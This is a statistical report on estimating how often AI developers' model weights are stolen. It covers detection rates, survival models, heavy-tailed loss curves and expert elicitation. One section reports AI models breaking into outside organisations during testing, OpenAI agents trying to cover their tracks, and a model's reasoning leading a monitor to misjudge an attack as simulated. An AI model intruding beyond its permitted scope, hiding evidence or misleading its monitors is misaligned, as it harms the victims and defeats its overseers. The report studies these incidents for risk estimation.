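DISA also estimated that the department faced about 250,000 attacks in 1995, when installations officially reported 559. In its summary, GAO concludes that about 1 attack in 500 was detected and reported. But if installations had reported real attacks as often as test attacks, 559 reports would imply at most about 80,000 attacks. The estimate of 250,000 must rest on some further assumption, and dividing a small count by a tiny q makes the result very sensitive to that assumption.

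If a theft of weights had only a 1.1% chance of becoming known, the clean record would be consistent with 13 thefts a year at each developer. That 1.1% is a poor guide to frontier developers today, because it comes from military sites in the early years of the internet. Even then, detection depended heavily on the defenders. The Air Force did better in its own tests, which officials credited to its larger and more experienced response team.

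A test can estimate q only if the testers are about as stealthy as the thieves and the defenders don't know that a test is under way. If the testers are less careful than a foreign intelligence service, the estimate of q will be too high. A developer could partly address this by running some tests with ordinary tools and others with its most skilled staff, which would give separate estimates for the two classes of intruder.

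Kutscher reports that in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations the victim was the first to find evidence of the intrusion, up from 43% in 2024. Both figures are shares of intrusions that somebody found, so they don't measure the probability that an intrusion is detected. That probability also depends on how many intrusions nobody found.

### Evidence from the intruder's own records

Searching old records can also reveal intrusions that nobody noticed at the time. These records are usually the victim's logs, which a skilled intruder may have altered or avoided. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the intruder's records instead, which it could do because the intruder was its own model, Claude.

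Claude broke into three organisations during tests. Two had not noticed until Anthropic told them on 27 July. Anthropic had not yet managed to contact the third, as Chan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* says that none of the targeted companies had discovered the breaches, but Anthropic had heard back from only two by then. The sample for estimating q is therefore zero detections out of two, because we don't know whether the third organisation noticed.

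If q were 0.9, there would be only a 1% chance that neither organisation noticed. At q = 0.5 the chance is 25%, and at q = 0.1 it is 81%. The 95% upper bound on q solves

(1 − q)² = 0.05

which gives 78%. So this is decent evidence that organisations like these don't catch nearly everything, and very little evidence about whether they catch half of intrusions or a tenth. With a Jeffreys prior, the estimate of q is 17%, and with a uniform prior it is 25%. Putting those values into the running example gives annual probabilities of 11.8% and 8.3% (using the Jeffreys prior for the rate), which is a lot to conclude from two companies' failure to notice something.

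The sample could also overstate or understate how often a frontier developer would miss an intrusion. Claude got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the victims probably had worse security than a frontier developer and were worse at spotting intruders. The earliest break-ins dated from April, so the victims had also had less than four months to notice, and some might have found the intrusion later. But Anthropic said in a longer assessment in September that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, whereas a spy would, and would be harder to find as a result.

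Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the attack by OpenAI's agents itself, largely with its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Those agents often tried to cover their tracks, but there were roughly 700 of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Operations on that scale are presumably easier to notice than a single quiet intruder. It would also be wrong to combine this case with Anthropic's two and report a detection rate of one in three, because this attack first became public through Hugging Face's own detection, while Anthropic's sample has the advantage of not depending on whether the victims noticed.

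#### Searches miss things too

Anthropic's July review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The review therefore found three of the four incidents now known, so its detection rate was at most 75%.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is much stronger evidence that few remain. But Anthropic already knew about all four when it began, so finding them again was a fairly easy test. Planting fake incidents in the records without telling the search's designers would give a better estimate of what it misses.

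The same assessment contains a small example of informative censoring. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have caught the three incidents from July. They would have missed the one that worried Anthropic most, which involved its Mythos 5 model, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the model was attacking a simulation rather than the real internet. An analyst relying on these monitors alone would have counted two of the three incidents and underestimated how serious they were. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block a model's actions, reliably caught this behaviour in tests.

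A much larger sample may already exist. By 26 September 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Some of that activity may not have been break-ins. If OpenAI asked 100 organisations that its agents had broken into whether they had noticed before it notified them, and 20 said yes, the 95% confidence interval for q would run from 13% to 29%. The estimate would still apply to ordinary organisations broken into by AI agents, not to a frontier developer facing a foreign intelligence service.

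## What does the time to a firm's first known compromise add?

The calculations so far have used the number of compromises in a given exposure and ignored how long each firm had been at risk before its first one. That timing could matter to a planner, because the risk may change as a firm gets older. An established company can worry less if intruders mostly succeed against new developers, but if the danger grows as models become more valuable, four years without a known compromise are weaker evidence that the next year will be safe.

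Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, originally a patient's death. It has two basic quantities. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a firm gets past time t without a compromise. The hazard, h(t), is the rate of compromise at time t among firms that have had none so far. If 100 firms reach their third year and five have their first compromise during it, the hazard that year is about 0.05. The two are linked by

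S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

### Eight invented firms

Suppose an analyst follows eight AI companies from the release of their first valuable model. Five have no known compromise when observation ends, so their times to first known compromise are right-censored.

| Firm | Years observed | Known compromise? | Widely known? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2 | No | No |
| C | 3 | Yes | Yes |
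| D | 4 | No | Yes |
| E | 5 | Yes | No |
| F | 6 | No | No |
| G | 7 | No | Yes |
| H | 8 | No | No |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the survival function changes only when a firm is compromised. Each time that happens, the analyst calculates the share of firms still under observation that were not compromised. The estimate at any point is the product of all the shares up to then.

| Year | Firms still under observation | Share that escaped | Estimated S(t) |
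| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 5/6 | 72.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 3/4 | 54.7% |

Firm B counts in the first row but not the second, because nobody was watching it by year 3. Dropping the five censored firms would lead to the conclusion that every firm is compromised within five years. Treating all five as having survived five years would put the survival estimate at 62.5%, which is too high because B and D left observation before then.

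With three events the estimate is very rough. An approximate 95% confidence interval for five-year survival runs from 14% to 83%.

### When does the clock start?

The time to a firm's first compromise could be counted from its founding, from when it first has a model worth stealing, or from when it first attracts public attention. OpenAI was just over seven years old when a hacker entered its internal forum in early 2023, but it had released ChatGPT only months earlier, in November 2022. The break-in therefore suggests that risk builds up slowly if we count from the founding, but that it is highest at the start if we count from ChatGPT's release. The founding date is useless for Microsoft, which was founded in 1975, long before it had AI models worth stealing.

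A firm's first valuable model, again identified by a computing threshold, seems the best starting point for measuring the time to a theft of weights, because there is little to steal before then.

Left truncation arises when firms enter a study only after surviving for a while. Suppose nobody paid attention to G and H until their fourth year, and they would have been left off the list if they had been compromised earlier. They then don't count as at risk in years 1 and 3. The three shares become 5/6, 3/4 and 3/4, and five-year survival drops from 54.7% to 46.9%. The rate rises from 3 events in 36 firm-years (0.083) to 3 in 28 (0.107).

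The six developers in the running example are on the list because they are prominent now, so the example may have some of this bias. The bias is probably small for stolen weights, because a theft would not usually stop a company from becoming prominent. OpenAI, for example, is prominent despite its forum breach.

### A constant hazard is the Poisson model again

If the hazard is a constant λ, a firm that goes t years without a compromise contributes exp(−λt) to the likelihood, and a firm first compromised at time t contributes λ exp(−λt). For d compromises in a total of T firm-years, the product is

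λ^d exp(−λT)

This likelihood is the Poisson likelihood apart from a factor that doesn't involve λ, so it gives the same estimates and bounds. For the running example it is exp(−24λ), as before. Survival analysis can therefore add something only if the hazard changes, for example with a firm's age, its fame or the value of its models.

#### The Weibull model

The Weibull model lets the hazard rise or fall steadily with age:

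S(t) = exp(−(λt)^p)

The hazard is proportional to t^(p−1), where t is the firm's age. It is constant if p = 1, falls with age if p is below 1, and doubles whenever age doubles if p = 2. For the eight firms, the best estimate of p is 1.26, with a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 2.9, so the data are compatible with a hazard that either falls or rises quickly with age.

When compromises are rare and the analyst follows every firm from the start for the same length of time, two known first compromises give a 95% interval for p whose upper end is 23 times its lower end. The analyst would need about 19 first compromises to have an 80% chance of distinguishing p = 2 from a constant hazard.

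#### The Cox model

The Cox model compares firms with different characteristics:

h(t) = h₀(t) exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all firms share, x is a characteristic such as fame, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio, the factor by which the characteristic multiplies the hazard. The analyst doesn't have to specify the baseline, because the model compares each compromised firm only with firms still at risk at the same age.

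Let θ be the hazard ratio for widely known firms. In year 1, four of the eight firms at risk are widely known, so the chance that A is the victim is θ/(4θ + 4). The corresponding chances are θ/(3θ + 3) for C in year 3 and 1/(θ + 3) for E in year 5. The product of the three chances is largest at θ = 3, so being widely known appears to triple the hazard, but the approximate 95% interval for θ runs from 0.25 to 36.

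To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the hazard, an analyst needs about 65 first compromises, even with firms split evenly between the two groups. Detecting a tripling takes about 26. Six developers can have at most six first compromises in total.

Researchers also use these models for company failures, as in *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026). The models suit bankruptcies much better than thefts of model weights, because official registers record bankruptcies, while nobody keeps a register of these thefts.

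### When the entry date is uncertain

Investigators often know only that an intruder got in between two dates, such as a clean audit and the day somebody found the intrusion. This is called interval censoring. A firm compromised between times L and R contributes S(L) − S(R) to the likelihood, where S(t) is the probability that a firm has not been compromised by time t. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, a firm that was clean at year 2 and compromised by year 4 contributes 81.87% − 67.03%, or 14.84%. This assumes that the audit would have found an intruder, which is doubtful for the most skilled intruders.

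Using the date a compromise was discovered instead of the date the intruder got in has little effect on an estimate of a constant rate, but it can reverse a conclusion about whether risk rises or falls as firms age. Suppose compromises are rare among firms watched for four years, and every intruder got in at year 1 but went unnoticed until year 2. The entry dates give a Weibull p of 0.72, which means the hazard falls over time, while the discovery dates give 1.44, which means it rises.

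In *Attributing Hacks*, Liu, Smola and colleagues (2016) applied interval censoring to websites. They knew when a site was blacklisted and when it had last appeared clean, but not when it was hacked. Their data included about 49,000 blacklisted sites and 337,000 archived pages from other sites, with 159,000 features of the pages' code that might reveal vulnerable software. They let each feature's effect on the hazard change over time, because software can suddenly become dangerous when somebody publishes a way to attack it.

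This model predicted hacks in held-out data much better than a Cox model with fixed effects. The comparison was a bit unfair to the Cox model, because Liu and colleagues gave it a simple baseline hazard, which removes much of its flexibility. Their model overfitted severely when they put no limits on how the effects could change, even with that much data. Still, the study is good evidence that the date can matter more than a target's age.

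### Firms that are never compromised

Cure models, named after patients whose disease never returns, are the survival-analysis version of zero-inflated models. A share π of firms is permanently safe:

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t)

S₀(t) is the survival function for firms outside the safe group. If there is a safe group, the survival curve should level off and stay level for a long time. The curve for the eight firms is flat at 54.7% after year 5, but only F, G and H are left by then, with a total of six firm-years. At a constant rate of 0.083 per firm-year, there is a 61% chance that none of the three would be compromised in that time, so the flat stretch is no reason to believe in a safe group.

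Under the running example's definition, a developer that offered all its models for download really would be immune, because it would have no secret weights to steal. For other developers, a cure model has a more serious problem, because a firm whose weights nobody can steal and a firm that would never notice a theft would both have no known compromise, however long they were observed.

Suppose each of the six developers has a 50% chance of being in a special group, and thieves steal from the others at a rate of 0.1 a year, always detected. The special group is either immune to theft or robbed at the same rate without ever finding out. In both cases, the chance that all six go four years without detecting a theft is 34%. The chances also match over any other period, so a clean record can't show which case is true, however long it is. After four clean years, a given developer's annual probability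 of theft is 3.8% if the special group is immune and 9.5% if it can't detect thefts. After another 20 clean years, the first figure would fall to 0.8%, while the second would still be 9.5%.

### What studies of real breaches found

Most published work concerns the time between breaches at the same organisation, not the time to the first. The largest of these studies, *Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?* (Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2017), covers 2,488 US breaches at 2,221 organisations from 2010 to 2016. Of these organisations, 172 had more than one breach, with 267 repeat breaches in total.

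Xu and colleagues describe this as a study of enterprises with at least two incidents, but it also includes organisations with only one, as censored cases. Leaving those out can make the average gap between breaches look much too short. If the true average gap were ten years and an analyst followed every organisation for seven years after its first breach, the average among those with a second breach would be 3.1 years. Ikegami and Kikuchi's model of breaches in Japan, which Xu and colleagues also mention, used the gaps at enterprises with several breaches, so it may have this bias.

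Buckman and colleagues fitted three models with the same characteristics.

| Model | How the hazard can change | Log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | Constant | −857 |
| Weibull | As a power of time since the last breach | −808 |
| Gompertz | By a fixed percentage each year | −760 |

A higher log-likelihood means a better fit, and these differences are very large for one extra parameter. The constant-hazard model fits worst, but the paper bases its conclusions on it.

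The Gompertz estimate is hard to believe, though. It implies that the hazard of another breach roughly doubles with each year since the last one, reaching 40 times its initial level after five years. Differences between organisations should instead make the average hazard fall over time. If half of all firms have a constant rate of 0.2 a year and half have 0.02, the average hazard among firms not yet compromised falls from 0.11 to 0.046 over ten years. This happens without any firm becoming safer, because the more vulnerable firms tend to be compromised sooner and leave the group.

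A rise in risk over calendar time can also look like an effect of age. The Cyentia Institute found that the probability of an incident has risen since 2008, so a firm founded that year would seem to become riskier as it aged even if age had no effect. But that rise is far too slow to explain a doubling every year.

Another weakness is that the dates are when breaches became public rather than when they happened. Yahoo's breaches of 2013 and 2014 were more than a year apart, but the company announced both within a few months of each other in 2016.

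Some of the estimated effects clearly reflect disclosure. Organisations that had to notify their state's attorney general had a hazard ratio of 1.48, and Buckman and colleagues suggest that such rules make breaches more likely to enter the dataset. (They report this as a 137% increase, but a ratio of 1.48 is a 48% increase.) Organisations whose previous breach was a hack had a ratio of 0.27 compared with those whose previous breach was of an unspecified type. That is an odd group that makes up only 2.5% of the records, so the low ratio may not show that organisations learned from being hacked.

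*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) studied listed US companies from 2005 to 2015. It also strongly rejected a constant hazard, and estimated a baseline gap of 2,048 days, or 5.6 years. It chose a normal distribution for the gaps, which is strange because that allows negative gaps. Even eleven years of data included too few breaches of each type to model the types separately.

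Results on security spending are more useful to a planner. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, fitted a Cox model to US healthcare organisations. When investment was measured by estimated cost, each extra unit of spending before any breach was associated with a 4% lower hazard, while spending in response to a breach had no detectable effect. But the difference between the two effects is uncertain, at about 1.7 standard errors if the estimates are independent. Academic institutions had 2.2 times the hazard of others, which is consistent with the higher intrusion counts that Leslie and colleagues found at research organisations.

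### What the method can do for six developers

With no known thefts, the Kaplan–Meier estimate stays at 100%, and the Cox model has nothing to compare. The Weibull model can't estimate p either, but an analyst can assume different values and see how much the results change. The next table measures time from the beginning of the four years for all six developers and gives each developer's chance of a theft in year five. It doesn't correct for thefts discovered late or never.

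| Assumed p | Hazard | Annual probability at the 95% upper bound | Annual probability, Jeffreys prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Falls with age | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| 1 | Constant | 11.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | Proportional to age | 24.5% | 4.4% |
| 3 | Proportional to age squared | 37.9% | 7.1% |

The results also depend on how long developers had been at risk when observation began. If each had already been at risk for ten years, p = 2 would give an upper bound of 14.0% and an estimate of 2.4%. These are close to the constant-hazard figures because a ten-year-old developer ages proportionally less in four years than a new one.

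A planner who thinks the danger is growing should probably treat the p = 2 row as a sensitivity check rather than a finding. Age, fame and model value have all risen at these companies over the same few years, so we could not tell which was responsible even after several thefts.

A wider group of companies would provide better evidence. If 100 AI companies each had a constant break-in rate of 0.1 a year and every break-in became known, 19 would have had their first break-in after about two years and 65 after about ten and a half. That would be enough data to test whether break-ins become more common as a company ages or becomes famous, but it would still provide little evidence about how many break-ins end in the theft of weights.

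## How do a few extreme losses change the estimate?

How many break-ins end in the theft of weights is a question about severity, which analysts of rare disasters usually estimate separately from frequency. If break-ins of every size occur at a rate λ, and X is the damage from one of them, then the rate of break-ins worse than some level u is

λ × P(X > u)

The near-miss calculation already had this form, because it multiplied a rate of break-ins by the 17% share that lead to theft.

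A total count of break-ins mostly reflects minor ones, so it can be a bad guide to the risk of disaster. Suppose a developer has one break-in a year on average, and 1% of break-ins are disastrous. A new defence stops 90% of the minor ones and none of the disastrous ones. The number of break-ins falls by 89%, but the developer still suffers a disaster every 100 years on average.

### Three curves for the size of a loss

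The lognormal distribution, used earlier for long delays, has a median of exp(μ) and a mean of exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss. The mean is far above the median when σ is large.

The Pareto distribution has a smallest loss, θ, and a tail index, α:

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α

Each tenfold increase in the size of a loss divides the probability of exceeding it by 10^α. If α is 1, a loss above $1 billion is a tenth as likely as one above $100 million. If α is 0.5, it is about a third as likely. A lower α therefore means a heavier tail.

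The generalised Pareto distribution describes only the part of a loss above a threshold u:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale, and a positive ξ equals 1/α. This curve is useful because a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that, for a wide range of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow it. An analyst can then ignore the small losses, but the theorem doesn't determine how high the threshold must be.

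#### When the mean is infinite

Under a Pareto distribution, the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less. We can see why by dividing the possible losses into bands of $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on. If α is 1, losses in each band are ten times as large as in the previous band but a tenth as likely, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. Because there is no last band, the total grows without limit. If α is 0.55, each band adds 2.8 times as much as the one before. If α is 1.24, each band adds only 58% as much as the one before, and the mean is αθ/(α − 1), which is 5.2 times the smallest loss, θ.

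The average of any actual sample is finite, which makes it look more trustworthy than it is. With α at 0.55, collecting ten times as many losses typically makes the average 6.6 times as high, because a larger sample is more likely to include an enormous loss. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021) compare three cases in *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age*. For normally distributed losses, the average becomes more precise as losses are added. For the Cauchy distribution, where α is 1, an average of 100 losses is as spread out as a single loss. For the Lévy distribution, where α is 0.5, an average of 100 losses is 100 times as spread out as a single loss.

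The mean loss can be very hard to estimate even when it is finite. If the tail exponent α is 1.24, halving the typical error of the average takes about 36 times as many losses, compared with four times as many for data with finite variance.

There is only so much money in the world, so no real loss is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept this but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that capping losses can give varying or misleading results. For example, a Pareto distribution that starts at $10 million with α at 0.55 has a mean of $164 million if every loss above $1 billion is counted as $1 billion, and a mean of $1.4 billion if the cap is $100 billion instead. With α at 1.24, the same change in the cap raises the mean only from $38 million to $47 million.

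### A worked example from published losses

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) covers 132,126 incidents from 2008 to 2020, mostly in the United States. Only 4,667 of them had a known loss above zero. The loss counts in the table are the published shares multiplied by 4,667.

| Loss above | Share of known losses | Number of losses | α implied since the previous row |
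| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 5% | 233 | |
| $100 million | 1.4% | 65 | 0.55 |
| $1 billion | 0.17% | 8 | 0.92 |

Each threshold is ten times the one before, so each α is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two consecutive shares. The first α is log(5/1.4), or 0.55, and the second is log(1.4/0.17), or 0.92.

If one Pareto distribution described all these losses, the two values of α would be about the same. With α at 0.55 throughout, about 18 losses would have exceeded $1 billion, but only 8 did. So the tail seems to get thinner towards the top. But the second value depends on those eight losses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 1.26. Because that interval includes 1, even a database of this size can't show whether the mean is finite.

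A lognormal distribution, whose mean is always finite, fits the largest losses about as well. The one that Shevchenko and colleagues fitted puts 1.6% of losses above $100 million and 0.20% above $1 billion, but it puts too many, 7.7%, above $10 million. Its mean is $16.8 million, which they report as the mean loss. However, the averages they list for each type of incident imply that the actual losses averaged $10.8 million. The largest 0.5% of losses, roughly 23 incidents, made up about half of the actual total.

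#### Joining severity to frequency

The known cases at AI developers give a rate of 0.33 per developer-year for any unauthorised access. If 1.4% of such cases cost more than $100 million, each developer would have a loss that large once every 216 years (0.0046 per developer-year). Losses above $1 billion would occur once every 1,800 years at each developer.

However, the 1.4% is a share of incidents with a known loss, while the 0.33 includes every known case. If all the incidents without a known loss cost less than $100 million, the share falls to 0.05%, and the average gap between losses of $100 million or more at one developer grows from 216 years to about 6,000. The true share is probably between 0.05% and 1.4%, because expensive incidents are more likely to leave a public record of their cost.

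### Why studies disagree about the mean

Most published estimates suggest an infinite mean. Chen and Wang cite work by Eling and co-authors that puts α for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) reports typical values of α below 0.5 for nearly every type of incident and industry. It uses 3,792 losses from the same commercial database that Shevchenko and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

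The main opposing study is Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*. It covers 60,985 losses that victims reported to the French Gendarmerie, a police force that serves mainly rural areas and the edges of cities. It estimates α at 1.24 for losses above €9,999, the top 3.4%. This implies a finite mean, which insurers need to set a premium.

#### The threshold

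Malavasi and colleagues used the Hill estimator, which is one divided by the average of ln(X/u) over all losses X above a threshold u. With a threshold of $10 million and three larger losses of $20 million, $50 million and $400 million, it gives an α of 0.50.

The Hill estimator can imply an infinite mean when the true mean is finite. If losses followed the lognormal curve fitted by Shevchenko and colleagues, the estimator would give the following values with unlimited data.

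| Threshold | Estimated α |
| --- | --- |
| Median loss | 0.39 |
| 95th percentile | 0.75 |
| 99th percentile | 0.93 |
| 99.9th percentile | 1.14 |

Malavasi and colleagues calculated α at a range of thresholds. For their main model, they chose the lowest threshold at which a statistical test did not reject the generalised Pareto distribution. For malicious data breaches that was about $26,000, so 86% of the losses counted as extreme. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) applied a similar rule to a later version of the database and got thresholds close to the median loss, from $65,000 in the earliest five-year period to $456,000 in the latest. A distribution can fit poorly even if the test does not reject it, and thresholds this low seem a weak basis for conclusions about billion-dollar losses.

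#### The victims and the method

The French study has a more suitable threshold, but its losses are less suitable. About 87% of them came from fraud, the median was €522 and the largest was €8 million. Roughly 5% of the losses in the mostly American database were larger than €8 million. Individuals and small businesses can't lose much more than they own, so a finite mean for their losses is weak evidence that the mean is finite for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

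Even the French result depends on the method. Dacorogna and colleagues report a range of 1.21 to 1.26 for α, but this measures only how much the estimate changes when they leave out a random tenth of the data. When they fitted the same tail by maximum likelihood, α was 1.02, with a range of 0.97 to 1.08, and the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less. Other standard methods gave values up to 1.61. Dacorogna and colleagues prefer their own method because it fits the most extreme losses better, although it underestimates the 99.5th percentile by almost half.

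Selective recording could also explain part of the disagreement. If a loss ten times as large were twice as likely to enter a database that draws on lawsuits and company filings, the observed α would be about 0.3 too low. A true value of 1.2 would then appear as 0.9.

#### Counting records instead of dollars

Wheatley and colleagues got around missing dollar figures by measuring breaches by the number of records stolen. For US hacks since 2014, they estimated α at about 0.35, down from 0.6 to 0.7 before 2007. A Pareto distribution truncated at the largest known hack, of 3 billion records, fitted significantly better than an ordinary Pareto, and a lognormal fitted as well as the truncated version. Truncation makes sense for records because nobody can steal more than the largest database holds. A truncated distribution always has a finite mean, but that mean depends heavily on the cutoff.

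The tail of costs can differ from the tail of records, because cost may not rise in proportion to the number of records. Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate that cost rises with the number of records to the power 0.76, based on moderate breaches, and another that the power is 0.3, based on data that include larger ones. If cost depended only on the number of records, α for cost would be α for records, 0.35, divided by that power, which gives 0.46 under the first estimate and 1.17 under the second. The mean cost of the same hacks would therefore be infinite under the first estimate and finite under the second.

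This dispute may never be settled because, as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) points out, nobody can be sure that real data come from an infinite-mean model. The average loss is unreliable either way. The chance of exceeding a stated loss is a better figure for planning because it exists whatever α is.

### What the IRIS 2025 figures add

The Cyentia Institute's 2025 study gives a median loss of $603,000, a mean of $14 million and a 95th percentile of $32 million for incidents from 2015 to 2024. The mean is 23 times the median, and probably about nine in ten incidents cost less than the mean. These figures come from a newer edition of the same commercial database, so they don't independently confirm the heavy tail.

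The figures for large companies are more relevant to AI developers. At firms with revenues above $10 billion, the median loss was $2.2 million and the 95th percentile was $266 million. The next table shows four ways to estimate losses above the 95th percentile, using Pareto curves that start at that percentile and a lognormal curve that matches both published figures. The times between losses are again based on a rate of 0.33 incidents per developer-year.

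| Assumed tail | Share above $500 million | Average gap at one developer | Share above $10 billion | Average gap at one developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto, α = 0.55 | 3.5% | 86 years | 0.68% | 450 years |
| Pareto, α = 0.92 | 2.8% | 110 years | 0.18% | 1,700 years |
| Pareto, α = 1.24 | 2.3% | 130 years | 0.06% | 5,400 years |
| Lognormal | 3.1% | 97 years | 0.19% | 1,600 years |

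The highest and lowest shares differ by a factor of 1.5 at $500 million, which is not far beyond the published 95th percentile, and by a factor of 12 at $10 billion. An analyst can therefore say something useful about a $500 million loss without settling the dispute over α, but the estimate for a $10 billion loss depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail.

The tail also changes over time and differs between types of incident. The Cyentia Institute found that the 90th percentile of losses from system intrusions fell from $221 million in 2008 to $7.4 million in 2024, while for ransomware it rose from $5 million to $27.6 million. The intrusion figures include only recorded costs, so their fall is not necessarily good news about theft.

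### Why recorded losses say little about stolen weights

The Cyentia Institute says its figures mainly reflect direct losses, such as response costs, lost revenue and lawsuits, and often leave out indirect and intangible harm. If someone steals a model's weights, most of the harm could be indirect or intangible. The developer still has the model and can keep selling access to it. There may be no customers to notify and nobody with grounds to sue. A database built from lawsuits and company filings might therefore show a small loss or none.

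The harm from a stolen model, much of it to people outside the company, depends on who has the copy, what they do with it and how soon better models make it obsolete. Stolen research secrets are even harder to put a price on, because a competitor who learns a training method may save months of work without anyone being able to prove it.

No thefts of weights are known, so there are no losses from which to estimate α. Using a value from data breaches assumes that the harm from stolen models has the same kind of tail as the cost of notifying customers and settling lawsuits, and there is no good reason to expect that.

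### A graded scale of harm

An alternative is to grade events by what happened. Wheatley and colleagues suggest a cyber version of the International Nuclear Event Scale, which has eight levels. Their scale would be simple, quick and approximate, and would leave out confidential details. They also want it to cover near misses, which are missing from databases that only record events above a minimum financial loss.

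For AI developers, the levels could follow the definitions of compromise. The next table applies such a scale to the three known break-ins by hostile outsiders in 24 developer-years, including the TanStack attack.

| Level | What the intruder did | Cases at this level or above | Rate per developer-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Got into the developer's systems | 3 | 0.13 |
| 2 | Reached internal research or code | 2 | 0.08 |
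| 3 | Took algorithmic secrets | 1 (arguable) | 0.04 |
| 4 | Took model weights | 0 | At most 0.125 (95% bound) |
| 5 | Used stolen weights to cause serious harm | 0 | At most 0.125 (95% bound) |

The last column is again λ × P(X > u), with levels in place of dollars. Putting level 4 at about 0.02 would assume that the pattern continues, with each step about half as likely as the one before. But the step from research secrets to weights could be much harder, because developers guard weights more closely, or much easier for an intruder who already has an administrator's access.

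Severity levels need to refer to facts an investigator can check. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* sorts incidents using broad labels based on a US government scheme. Among the types it classes as likely, "high severity" incidents cost $8.1 million on average and "medium severity" ones cost $19.5 million. The medians were much closer, at $540,000 and $460,000 respectively, so a few huge losses probably explain why the medium-severity average is higher. Still, someone who used the labels to rank incidents by average cost would put these two in the wrong order.

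Nobody can add up the levels on a graded scale or compare them with a security budget, but a planner can work out how bad a level 4 event must be for a defence to be worthwhile. If the annual chance of a theft is 2%, the $20 million programme that halves that chance breaks even when a theft would do $2 billion of harm. If the chance is 10%, the break-even harm is $400 million. Deciding whether the harm would exceed $2 billion still takes judgement, but it is much easier than estimating a whole curve of losses.

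## How much can expert judgement and forecasting add?

Estimates of how often thefts happen also rely on judgement, usually one analyst's, for the prior, the detection probability q and the share of break-ins that end in theft. Structured elicitation collects such numbers from several experts and lets others check how they were produced. Forecasting sites and prediction markets also publish probabilities of theft, but their questions often cover something slightly different.

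### From a question to a number

Most procedures descend from the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. One modern version is the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For the running example it would work like this:

1. The analyst writes a question that can be read in only one way, such as "How many times in 2027 will an outside intruder copy unreleased weights from one of these six developers, whether or not anyone finds out?"
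2. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range.
3. The experts see one another's answers and discuss their reasons.
4. Each expert privately revises the estimates.
5. The analyst combines the revised estimates, usually by averaging.

The private first round stops people from simply following the most senior person in the room.

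The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put questions from earlier human studies to panels of language models playing experts. On a ransomware scenario, the models' answers differed systematically from the human panel's. The written reasons showed that the question was ambiguous about what to assume, and clearer instructions produced consistent estimates.

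Two other methods differ from IDEA mainly in how they combine the answers.

| Method | Role of discussion | How the answers are combined | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDEA | Between two private rounds | Usually an equal-weight average | Poor judges count as much as good ones |
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | After private judgements | The group agrees on what an impartial observer would now believe | A forceful member can sway the group |
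| Cooke's classical model | None required | An average weighted by performance on test questions | The weights depend on the choice of questions |

### Equal weights and performance weights

In Cooke's model, experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For each one they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% above the highest. With N seed questions, the analyst calculates

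2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in band i and pᵢ is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a chi-squared approximation. The weight is this score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts with very low calibration scores usually get no weight.

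Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions and then estimate one developer's annual probability of theft.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True values in the four bands | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score (illustrative) | 1 | 2 |
| Weight | 77% | 23% |
| Annual probability of theft | 2% | 12% |

Weighting the two experts equally gives a combined estimate of 7.0%, and weighting them by performance gives 4.3%. If both experts had answered twenty questions with the same proportions in each band, A's weight would rise to 97% and the combined estimate would fall to 2.3%.

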